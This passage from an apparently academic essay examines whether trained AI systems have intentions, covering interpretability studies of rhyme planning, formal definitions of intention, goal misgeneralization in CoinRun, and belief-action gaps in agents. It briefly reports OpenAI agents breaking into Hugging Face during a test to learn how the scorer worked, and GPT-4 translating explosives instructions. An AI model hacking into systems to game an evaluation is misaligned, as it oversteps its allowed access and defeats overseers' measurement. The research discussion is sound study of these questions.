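Whether a method allows for modified actions depends on whether its calculation uses the selected action or the executed one. An earlier explanation was that Sarsa allows for them and Q-learning does not because Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning that it evaluates the policy the agent is currently following rather than the best one it could follow. But Virtual Sarsa, a variant that draws the next action in its calculation from the virtual policy even if the robot then does something else, is also on-policy and ignores the modifications. Langlois and Everitt trained each of the four methods 100 times in a small simulated environment, and every run ended with the policy their theory predicted.

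The results also depend on what the designers count as an action. If the robot recorded the turn its policy selected instead of the turn it made, the crossed wires would be part of its environment. Even with Q-learning, it would learn that selecting "right" at the junction leads to 10 points. Ignoring a fault can also cause another problem. A robot trained by Q-learning on its executed actions has no incentive to avoid wearing out its motors if the only effect is that they later carry out its selections badly.

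When the robot turns right, it executes a different action from the one its policy selected. A language model that decides on one act in its reasoning and then performs another is a different case, because the same policy produces both the reasoning and the act.

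## Can a trained system have intentions, and how could one test for them?

Suppose a traveller asks a language model with access to booking software to get him home on Sunday evening. The model writes that it will book the seven o'clock flight, and then books the nine o'clock one. This is a slip only if the model intended to book the earlier flight and still had that intention when it booked the later one. If it had no intention, the traveller still has the wrong ticket, but the model has not departed from any intention of its own.

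One answer is that a system has intentions if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well. Another is that it has them if some of its internal states function as plans do in people. A third is that trained systems have no intentions, or have not yet been shown to have any. Bratman's planning theory offers a standard for comparing these answers. A planning agent's intentions resist reconsideration, have to be consistent with its other intentions and beliefs, and lead it to settle on means of carrying them out.

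### Intentions as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we can often predict a system best by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them. He called this the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a chess program, whose next move is usually easier to predict by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by working through its code.

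Freire and colleagues treat the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. Dennett went further in "True Believers" (1981), arguing that to have beliefs just is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the stance. On this view, the booking model intends to get the traveller home if we can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has this intention.

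A system that passes Dennett's test will tend to be means–end coherent, because ascribing an intention to it predicts little unless it takes suitable means. It will also tend to be consistent, because an observer who ascribed conflicting aims to it would not know what to expect. Passing the test is weaker evidence of stability, since a chess program may work out its best move afresh every turn and so "want" to protect its queen on two successive moves even though nothing carries over from one to the next.

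Behaviour can sometimes show whether a system has settled on a plan or only wants an outcome. Bratman's traveller keeps his plan to fly even when he hears of a slightly better way to spend the evening, because reconsidering is not worth the trouble. A program that recalculates everything would switch for the smallest gain. We could wait until the booking model has chosen a flight and then show it one that is a pound cheaper. If it always switches, we have grounds for saying that it wants a cheap journey home, but not that it had settled on a particular flight.

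Slips are awkward for an approach that assumes sensible behaviour. Someone who saw only the driver's turn at the junction would predict her route best by supposing that she intended to go to the old house. The observer could correct that mistake by watching until she noticed where she was and turned round. To recognise a slip from behaviour, we need to see what the system does when it discovers the error. The booking model's error would look more like a slip if the model noticed the nine o'clock ticket and changed it without a prompt.

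### A rhyme chosen in advance

The second answer depends on what happens inside the system. In the planning theory, intentions control conduct and guide further thinking. If an internal state of a trained network did both, there would be good reason to call it an intention.

Poetry provides a simple test. A language model writes one fragment at a time, so it could improvise a couplet and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

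The numbers inside a language model are hard to interpret because most of them contribute to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculations using 30 million "features". Many of these features are active when the text involves a particular word or idea. The researchers could then turn a feature up or down in the original model and see how the model's writing changed.

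Researchers gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise.

A feature can be active without affecting anything, so the researchers intervened. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They then suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features and turned up a "green" feature they had found in another poem. This changed the model's prediction of the last word, but only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

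Finally, in a random sample of 25 poems, they strengthened the model's feature for either "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases, usually by writing a different line. For instance, after a first line about the silver moon, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that their second network may have missed some features, or that the model does not always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these. The experiments are good evidence that the model sometimes selects a rhyme in advance, but not that it usually does.

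### How much planning is there?

Other researchers have tried to define planning more exactly. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if it represents a later word early in the text and that representation influences the words leading up to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* similarly requires that the representation help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that make it fit. For example, some models have features for a word such as "accountant" that cause them to write "an" rather than "a" before it, and removing these features changes what they write. The same study found that models writing rhyming couplets often identify a rhyme in advance, but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

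Planning also seems to depend on a model's size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this by altering rhyme features and checking whether the words before the rhyme changed too. A model's words vary anyway when it chooses them partly at random, so the paper compared the changes with this variation. The intervention changed the earlier words more than chance did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

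*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found something similar in four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. Changing the features at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, but changing them right before the rhyming word sometimes changed it. In another experiment, Jacopin turned up a word's feature at the line break and let the models write the whole line. The word came first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change.

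These experiments used features that make a model produce a word, so Jacopin might have missed a plan that the models stored in some other form. In the last experiment, which did not rely on features, Jacopin replaced the models' entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin concludes that the Anthropic finding may not extend to models this small, not that it was wrong.

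*What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning mechanisms in other models that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also mentions that when researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, the model's written reasoning often becomes a justification of that answer. The answer must therefore have influenced the model before it wrote the reasoning that supposedly led to it.

The rhyme features in the larger models function partly like a plan. They are active before the line begins and shape the words that lead to the rhyme, which is close to means–end coherence. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, although the line could end in only one of them. A person can have conflicting desires like this, but someone who has settled on one ending has ruled out the other. The experiments also did not test whether a model resists reconsidering its rhyme, and a commitment that lasts for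 one line is brief compared with a plan for Sunday. The features may therefore be closer to options under consideration than to an intention.

### No, or not yet

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems in a way that treats them like people. In later work that Freire and colleagues discuss, he and others suggest thinking of a language model's conversation as role-play. An actor who says on stage that he will leave for Moscow does not intend to go, and the booking model's "I will book the seven o'clock flight" might likewise express no intention.

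This comparison works well for conversation but less well when a model can act. The actor does not buy a ticket to Moscow, but the booking model does, and what the model wrote earlier may affect which ticket it buys. We can still say the model is playing the part of a travel agent, but if playing the part includes finding flights, avoiding clashes and correcting mistakes, it is less clear what else the model would need in order to intend the journey.

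Freire and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality, rather than behaviour that leads us to ascribe it to them. They describe a dispute about whether models mean to communicate. Montemayor argued that GPT-3, an early language model, had no communicative intentions because it had no goals of its own and could not take part in a joint activity. Attah replied that models may have such intentions in a weak sense, since they select among many things they could write. Freire and colleagues doubt that having many possible outputs is enough for communicative intentions.

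Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that a system must remain identifiable over time and behave consistently to be an agent at all, and that four properties of language models make this difficult for agents built from them. A model keeps no record from one exchange to the next. It selects its words partly by chance, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what it writes. And it receives everything, including its own goals and surroundings, as pieces of text.

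The lack of a record threatens stability, because a commitment the model expressed in one exchange disappears unless someone includes it in the next. Developers often supply the earlier text or a summary of it. Perrier and Bennett reply that the agent's apparent persistence then depends on how someone selects and edits the text. But people also rely on diaries to remember their decisions. If the booking agent reads its own notes, keeps to the plan in them and fills in the missing steps, the model and its notes together do much of what Bratman expects of a planner, even if the model alone does not.

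Chance and sensitivity to wording are more serious problems. Bratman's traveller would not give up his flight just because somebody called it a "plane", nor would he intend to fly on some occasions and stay at the hotel on others for no reason. People sometimes have inconsistent plans, but they normally try to resolve conflicts they notice. We could test whether an agent does this by showing it two incompatible bookings it has made. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring how stable such agents are before, during and after their use. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that an agent has lasting intentions, but agents could differ in this respect.

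### Was the act intended, and for what?

Even if a system can have intentions, we need a way to find out what it intended on a given occasion. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose a method for agents that maximise expected utility. They assume we know which actions the agent could take, what it believed about their effects and how much it valued each result.

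They first define an intended action as one the agent performed when it had at least one alternative and expected none to be better. The nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle fails the last condition because he would have preferred not to hit anyone.

The driver's turn at the junction fails for the same reason, since she thought it better to take the road to her new house. This seems correct, but the definition also classifies weak-willed actions as unintended. Someone who thinks it would be best to take out the garbage but decides to stay on the couch chooses an option she considers worse. To count her decision as intended, we would have to say that her utilities at that moment favoured the couch, whatever she judged best. The man who means to skip breakfast but then forgets about breakfast altogether satisfies the definition, because he considered skipping it the best option.

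The climber whose nerves loosen his grip is a harder case, because he would be better off without the other man's weight. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he had no alternative by the time he let go, so his action was not intended. But whoever models the case has to decide that he had no alternative, and earlier theories struggled to explain this same loss of control.

Under a second definition, an agent intends to affect something if, roughly, some alternative action would have been at least as good had the effect been certain anyway. A doctor operates on a patient with lung cancer because the operation affects whether the patient lives. The doctor would have no reason to operate if the patient's fate were the same without surgery, so the doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives.

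This does not yet distinguish saving the patient from killing him, since both affect whether he lives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the intended result is the best one the agent considers possible, which here is the patient's recovery. They acknowledge that this sounds odd when success is unlikely. If the chance of remission is 30 per cent, we would more naturally say the doctor *hopes* to cure the patient.

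The verdict can also depend on which alternatives we consider. In one of their examples, a philanthropist called Daniel values each school or clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1.

| Option | Schools | Clinics | Value to Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Daniel chooses programme 1, and we would naturally say that he intends to support both schools and clinics. But suppose the five schools were guaranteed. Programme 2 would then be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8, so the schools alone explain his choice and he does not seem to intend to support the clinics. This problem disappears if we compare programme 1 only with doing nothing. Guaranteeing the schools would raise the value of doing nothing to 5, and guaranteeing the clinics would raise it to 4, so neither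 alone would bring it above 8. Guaranteeing both would raise it to 9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose which alternatives to compare, called the "reference set".

### The garage fire

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) keep this basic idea but object to the rule that the intended result is the best possible one. They imagine a program that recommends videos and earns more the longer a user watches. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program, although nothing it recommends makes this more likely. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep. It does not intend an ordinary user to keep watching, even though that is why it recommends the videos it does.

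In the repaired definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other policy would have made that policy at least as good. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set would satisfy this inequality. The full definition also allows *Y* to be fixed in some circumstances and not others. This deals with the sleeping user, because when the user falls asleep, the outcome would have been the same whatever the program did.

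In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob, the fire costs him 10, and he does not care about the car. Setting the fire is then worth 100 − 10 = 90, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. To find out what he intended, we change what would happen if he left it alone:

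| Guaranteed even if Bob leaves the garage alone | Value of leaving it alone | At least 90? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The payment | 100 | Yes |
| The burnt car | 0 | No |
| Both | 100 | Yes, but the payment alone is enough |

Bob intended to get the payment, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the payment had been certain anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car had been certain to burn. Guaranteeing both outcomes also satisfies the inequality, but the set of intended outcomes must be no larger than necessary, which excludes the car.

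The definition uses sets because people can have several reasons for acting. Suppose the payment is worth only 60, but Bob also wants the site cleared, which is worth 40 to him. The fire is still worth 90. Leaving the garage alone would be worth 60 if the payment were guaranteed, 40 if the clearance were guaranteed, and 100 if both were. Only guaranteeing both makes it worth more than the fire, so Bob intended both.

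The law sometimes also treats a nearly certain side effect as intended, which would include the car. Ward and colleagues set this broader notion aside. Under their definition, as in Bratman's account, a person can knowingly cause a side effect without intending it.

They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome according to its own beliefs. So an agent cannot intentionally cause something that it thinks it has no power to affect. They further prove that, in a diagram whose arrows show what influences what, an outcome can be intended only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to something the agent values. Bob's diagram has an arrow from his decision to the car, but none from the car to anything he cares about. Conversely, wherever such a path exists, there are some values and probabilities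 for which the agent intends the outcome.

The same reasoning applies to intermediate steps. If a robot has to collect beans and start an espresso machine to fetch coffee, it intends those steps too, because it would skip any that were guaranteed to happen without it. The definition therefore reflects means–end coherence. But it covers only the intention *with which* an agent acts, not intentions for the future, so a system could satisfy it without having any plan that resists reconsideration.

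### Applying the definition to a slip

Suppose that getting home is worth 10 to the driver. The old street is pretty, so seeing it is worth 1 to her, but she has no thought of going there. By a slip, she takes the road to the old house. If the only alternative we consider is the road to the new house, the calculation is short:

EU(old road) = 1 ≤ EU(new road) = 10

The inequality holds even when no outcome is guaranteed, so the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies it is the empty set. The definition therefore implies that she did not intentionally cause anything by taking the old road. The same is true of any agent who judged its only alternative to be already at least as good as what it did.

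We can add a third option, driving round the car park in circles, which is worth 0. Ward and colleagues' definition requires only that at least one alternative in the reference set satisfy the inequality, and they hold that alternative fixed in their proofs when they look for the smallest set. The old road is worth 1, so it is better than circling, but guaranteeing that she sees the old street would raise the value of circling to 1, which satisfies the inequality. The definition now implies that she intentionally caused herself to see the old street, even though her state of mind is the same and we have only added an option that nobody would want.

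Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition avoids this result because it compares the action with the *best* alternative in the reference set. As long as the road to the new house is in the set, the best alternative is worth at least 10, and adding a worse one makes no difference. But if Daniel has to compare programme 1 with the best alternative, he seems to intend to support only the schools. The looser wording, which gives the wrong result for the driver, avoids this problem by allowing a comparison with any alternative. We can then compare programme 1 with doing nothing, and Daniel intends to support both.

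One could combine the two definitions by first checking that the agent thought no alternative better, and only then asking what the action was for. Daniel's choice would pass the first step, but the driver's turn would not, so we would conclude that she intended nothing by it. That is a better conclusion than that she intended to see the old street, but it still omits that she took the turning in order to get home.

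Under this calculation, getting home cannot count as something she intended, because the road she took did not lead there. We could add to her beliefs that the old road led home, but that would turn the slip into a mistake in judgement. Or we could apply the definition to the action she chose instead of the one she executed. This gives the right result, because the only reason to choose driving home over circling the car park is that it gets her home. But we would already have to know what she had chosen. We use the definition to infer an agent's reasons from what it does, assuming that it does what its reasons favour, and a slip is an exception to that assumption.

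### From behaviour to intention

We usually do not know what a trained system believes or values, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test that doesn't require us to know either. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the system still acts the same way. If it changes its behaviour, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, would leave it alone if the insurer paid him anyway, but he would still burn it if Alice's car were going to burn anyway.

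They prove that the behavioural test agrees with the definition if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it does what is best by its own utilities however we change the situation. The proof depends on π keeping the same value when its outcomes are guaranteed, because those outcomes would have occurred anyway.

1. Suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ when we guarantee the outcomes. An optimal agent would not switch to something worse, so π̂ must now be at least as good as π. This is the inequality in the definition.
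2. Suppose instead that the inequality holds. If π̂ is now better than π, an optimal agent must switch.
3. If the two are equally good, an optimal agent could do either. Ward and colleagues therefore also assume that it follows π instead of π̂ only when π is strictly better.

Both directions of the test can fail when an agent slips. Suppose the insurer promises to pay Bob whatever happens, but he already has the match in his hand and absent-mindedly strikes it. His behaviour has not changed, so the test implies that he did not intend to get the money. Or suppose he hears that Alice's car is about to be scrapped, and the news distracts him so much that he forgets to light the fire. His behaviour has changed, so the test implies that he intended to destroy the car.

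Human slips follow habits, and particular cues set them off. Guaranteeing an outcome usually changes those cues too, so the same error may occur each time the test is repeated, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out. Tests of language models have a similar problem. Researchers guarantee an outcome by changing the text, and small changes of wording can affect the reply for unrelated reasons. A careful test would compare the effect of that change with the effect of irrelevant rewordings, much as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* compares its interventions with ordinary variation.

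The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat leaves the heating off if we guarantee that the room will be warm, so by this test it seems to intend a warm room. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and think ascribing intentions is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. Their behavioural test is therefore close to Dennett's approach. Someone who thinks intentions require stable plans can accept all their theorems and still deny that every system that passes the test has intentions.

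### An early test of GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They argue that GPT-4 is roughly robustly optimal because it adapts to many kinds of task, but admit it is unclear how far this is true.

In one demonstration, researchers instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and asked the user to guess it. When the researchers changed the user's message so that it already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed that this was a great choice and stopped hinting. When they changed the message to suggest an apple, GPT-4 approved of the apple but still hinted at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

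GPT-4's agreement about the banana proves little by itself, because an assistant without any instruction would probably have agreed too. Its reply about the apple is better evidence, because it could have accepted a good breakfast suggestion but kept working towards the word in its instructions.

In a variation, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. It wrote that it first needed to get the user to say "monkey", and once the user had, it moved on to "banana". This resembles means–end coherence, although the instructions had already supplied the means. It also leaves open whether such written reasoning reliably describes what a model is doing.

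The researchers also tested an aim they had not put in the instructions. A user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added to the message that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help, which is plausible.

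These are single exchanges, and the researchers had to judge for themselves whether a reply had changed in meaning. They also describe a case in which the test seems to go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it translated the text into English. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to know how to make C-4 already, GPT-4 refused. Since guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed its behaviour, a naive use of the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives.

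Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the French text was about until the added sentence named the explosive. It would then be like the nephew who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and it would not have intended to teach the user to make C-4. The second is that it may have known from the start, and naming the explosive changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, both of which its training had encouraged. In that case, they think, it may have taught the user intentionally.

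The researchers could check whether the guarantee mattered by naming C-4 in the request while having the user say they know nothing about it. If GPT-4 still refused, the word "C-4" would explain the change in its behaviour, and the original test would give no reason to think that GPT-4 meant to teach anyone anything.

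## When a trained agent departs from its trained goal, does it do so intentionally?

GPT-4's training had encouraged it both to be helpful and to avoid harm, so it is unclear which goal it would have departed from by translating the explosives recipe. The same problem affects every trained system, because an action can depart from the designers' goal or the training signal and still carry out the goal the system acquired. The cleaning robot's action did this when it spent an hour brushing the black rug. If the robot has intentions at all, it brushed the rug intentionally. An action can be a slip only if it departs from the acquired goal, because the designers' goal and the goal set by the training signal are not the system's own.

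Suppose the traveller asks the booking model for the seven o'clock flight and gets a ticket for nine o'clock. At least four explanations are possible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Did the model book the later flight intentionally? |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent pursuit of another goal.** During training, people mostly accepted late flights, and the model learned to look for those. | It finds a late flight even when the website changes or the usual one is full. | Yes, if it has intentions at all |
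| **Failure to carry out a goal it has.** The model is working towards the seven o'clock flight but selects the wrong one. | It orders a taxi in time for seven o'clock, and it changes the ticket when it sees the error. | No, and the booking may be a slip |
| **Variation with no stable goal behind it.** Nothing in the model favours one flight for long. | Repeated runs produce a scatter of flights, and the model leaves each one as it is. | No, but it had no intention to depart from either |
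| **Loss of the goal over a long task.** After forty messages about hotels, the request for seven o'clock no longer affects what the model does. | It would have booked correctly at the start, and does so again after a reminder. | Only if it has adopted another goal in the meantime |

Real cases are harder to sort, because some of this evidence fits more than one explanation.

### The coin at the end of the level

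The standard example of an agent competently pursuing another goal comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

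Shah and colleagues discussed the same agent in another 2022 paper, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*. They stressed that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the training signal is correct. Unlike the cleaning robot's designers, the CoinRun researchers rewarded the agent for exactly what they wanted it to do, which was to get the coin. But in every training level, reaching the end earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other.

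Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test to this agent. If an agent runs to the end in order to get the coin, it should stop running there once it can get the coin without doing so. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still headed for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent did not intend to get the coin. If they are right, collecting coins in training was a side effect of reaching the end, although nobody watching at the time could have known this.

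Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is not feasible to check whether the coin was one of several reasons that were sufficient only together. So the test shows only that getting the coin was not on its own a sufficient reason for the agent to run to the end.

The test also doesn't show what the agent did intend. It may have been trying to reach the end or to get as far to the right as possible, which are the same in an ordinary level. One could find out by starting the agent at the far right to see whether it stays there, or by building a level that ends on the left. The agent's skill at getting past different obstacles in each level is at least evidence against the simplest alternative, that it had only learned a fixed series of movements. If an acquired goal of this kind is enough for an intention, the agent ran to the end intentionally. It did not intentionally pass up the coin, just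 as the man at the light switch did not intentionally alert the burglar.

More varied training changes the result. Ward and colleagues report that an agent trained with coins in many places goes for the coin wherever it is, and stops heading for the end when the coin is in front of it. By the behavioural test, this agent intends to get the coin. Later researchers have mostly looked for ways to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. Armstrong and colleagues reported in *CoinRun* (2023) that their agent could learn to pursue the coin without any new reward information from the levels where the coin had moved. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of choosing training levels in simple grid worlds. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels often learned the wrong goal. Agents did better, though not perfectly, when the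 training procedure selected levels where they got much less reward than they could have.

An agent's behaviour reveals more about its goals when it has more ways to pursue them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, inferred in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

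### Reporting a wall and walking into it

To show that a system has failed to carry out a goal of its own, we need evidence of the goal that does not come from the failed action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure such failures in gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable language model from OpenAI. They put the model in a nine-by-nine maze with 39 open squares, a key, a locked door and a goal behind the door. At each step, the model received a text map of the whole maze and was told whether it held the key. It then wrote out some reasoning and moved one square left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts.

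The researchers needed estimates of what the model believed and what it valued. For its beliefs they trained probes, which are small programs that guess a fact, such as the model's position, from the numbers inside it. For its values they worked backwards from its moves, searching for a value for each situation that would make the moves it had chosen as probable as possible. They could then define the belief–action gap for a move *a* as

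R = maxₐ′ E[V(*a*′)] − E[V(*a*)]

Here V(*a*) is the value of the situation the move leads to. E is an average over the situations the model might be in, weighted by the probability the probes assign to each. The gap is therefore the difference in expected value between the best available move and the one the model made, calculated from estimates of the model's own beliefs and values.

Suppose the probes give an 80 per cent chance that the model takes itself to be next to the door and a 20 per cent chance that it takes itself to be one square to the left:

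| Move | Value if next to the door (80%) | Value if one square to the left (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Up | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |

If the model goes up, the gap is 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8. A model that knew its position for certain would go right from the first square and up from the second, for an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8. The difference of 4.8 − 4.2 = 0.6 is a loss due to uncertainty, which Okcu and colleagues measure separately.

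When Okcu and colleagues made the model choose a move at once, the average gap was 0.467, compared with 0.268 after it had reasoned. The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the decisions where all the probes had guessed correctly, so wrong guesses by the probes cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that some failures come from how a model turns information into action rather than from missing information.

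But the estimates behind these numbers are weak. In situations the probes had not been trained on, they identified the model's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and only 13.1 per cent afterwards, compared with about 2.6 per cent for guessing. The probes' top prediction was nearly always within one square of the right answer before reasoning, but only 60.8 per cent of the time afterwards. The inferred values predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves.

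The method may also account for part of the fall in the gap. When the probes spread their estimate over many positions, the expected values of the four moves tend to be closer together, so a poor move appears less bad. The combined loss from the gap and uncertainty fell much less, from 0.681 to 0.582. The researchers also inferred the model's values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not measured on one fixed scale.

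A more basic difficulty in looking for slips is that the procedure infers values from behaviour, selecting those that make the model's moves reasonable. If the model regularly made the same wrong move out of habit, the procedure would tend to assign a high value to wherever that move led, much as an observer who saw only the driver's route would misjudge what she wanted. The gap can therefore reveal occasional failures more easily than regular ones.

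Okcu and colleagues also tracked how 1,276 decisions developed by interrupting the model's reasoning at many points and making it choose a move. On average, its choice changed six times before settling. The median settling point was 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning, so about half of what the model wrote came after its choice had stopped changing.

Corrections of fact rarely explained these changes. At various points, the researchers asked the model six questions about its situation, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its answers was correct. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it answered all six questions correctly before and after the switch.

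The settling point is defined as the point after which the model's preference did not in fact change. This does not show that the preference would have resisted change, as we would expect if the model had formed an intention. In another experiment, one sentence was inserted into the model's reasoning, asserting that its second choice was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the sentence always switched its preference. Even at 0.95 or above, it did so 62.5 per cent of the time, whereas a neutral sentence switched the preference in only 9.6 per cent of all cases. The preference became harder to overturn as the model grew more confident, but an intention in Bratman's sense should not give way so easily.

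In the clearest but least common kind of failure, the model tried to walk into a wall. This happened three times in a small set of decisions chosen for study. Each time, when the researchers asked about the same map in a separate query, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. The information was available to the model in the sense that the right question elicited it, but it did not prevent the move.

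We have the same kind of evidence about the driver, who could have told a colleague the right way home. In both cases, though, the answer was not given at the time of the action. The separate query may have led the model to work out something it had not worked out when it moved. If so, its move rested on an oversight or a false assumption about the map, and was closer to a mistake in judgement than a slip.

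A second kind of evidence for a slip is that the agent recognises the error and corrects it, but this experiment could not provide such evidence. The model received no record of its earlier moves, so after bumping into the wall it saw the same map as before and could not know that it had just failed to move. Okcu and colleagues warn that their terms, including "belief" and "preference", describe measurements and are not evidence of intentionality. The three cases could be slips, but calling them slips would require showing that the model was still trying to reach the goal when it chose the blocked direction.

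Schmied and colleagues, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), had earlier found a related failure, a "knowing–doing gap" between what models write and what they do. They had language models play games that included a choice among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing well sometimes means trying a machine with few plays so far, because it may turn out to be the best. The models often wrote out the correct calculation but then picked the machine with the best record to date. Further training, which rewarded the models for good choices they made after their own reasoning, narrowed the gap.

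This is easier to observe than the belief–action gap, because the correct calculation is written out. But a person can work out what a textbook recommends without deciding to do it. A model that calculates which machine to try and then picks another has departed from its calculation. Whether it has also departed from an intention depends on whether the calculation had settled what it would do.

### Errors that scatter

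Sometimes a system fails differently each time, and we may doubt that it was aiming at anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a system's error is of this kind. They run a model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the extent to which its results differ from their own average. Suppose the correct setting for a thermostat is 20 degrees, and three models set it repeatedly:

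| Model | Settings | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 23 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 17 half the time, 23 half the time | 20 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 20 half the time, 24 half the time | 22 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

Models A and B have the same total error, but A looks like it is pursuing the wrong temperature, while B seems to have no settled target. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column "error-incoherence".

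Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The share of error from variance was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more steps. On a single question, it was also higher in a model's longer attempts than in its shorter ones. In a summary of the work, the researchers call the link with long tasks their most robust finding.

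Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were less scattered on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, although the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance were both lower in larger networks, but bias fell faster with size. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

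They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is a system that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. On their description, the system has a goal but fails to carry it out because it is distracted, much like the driver.

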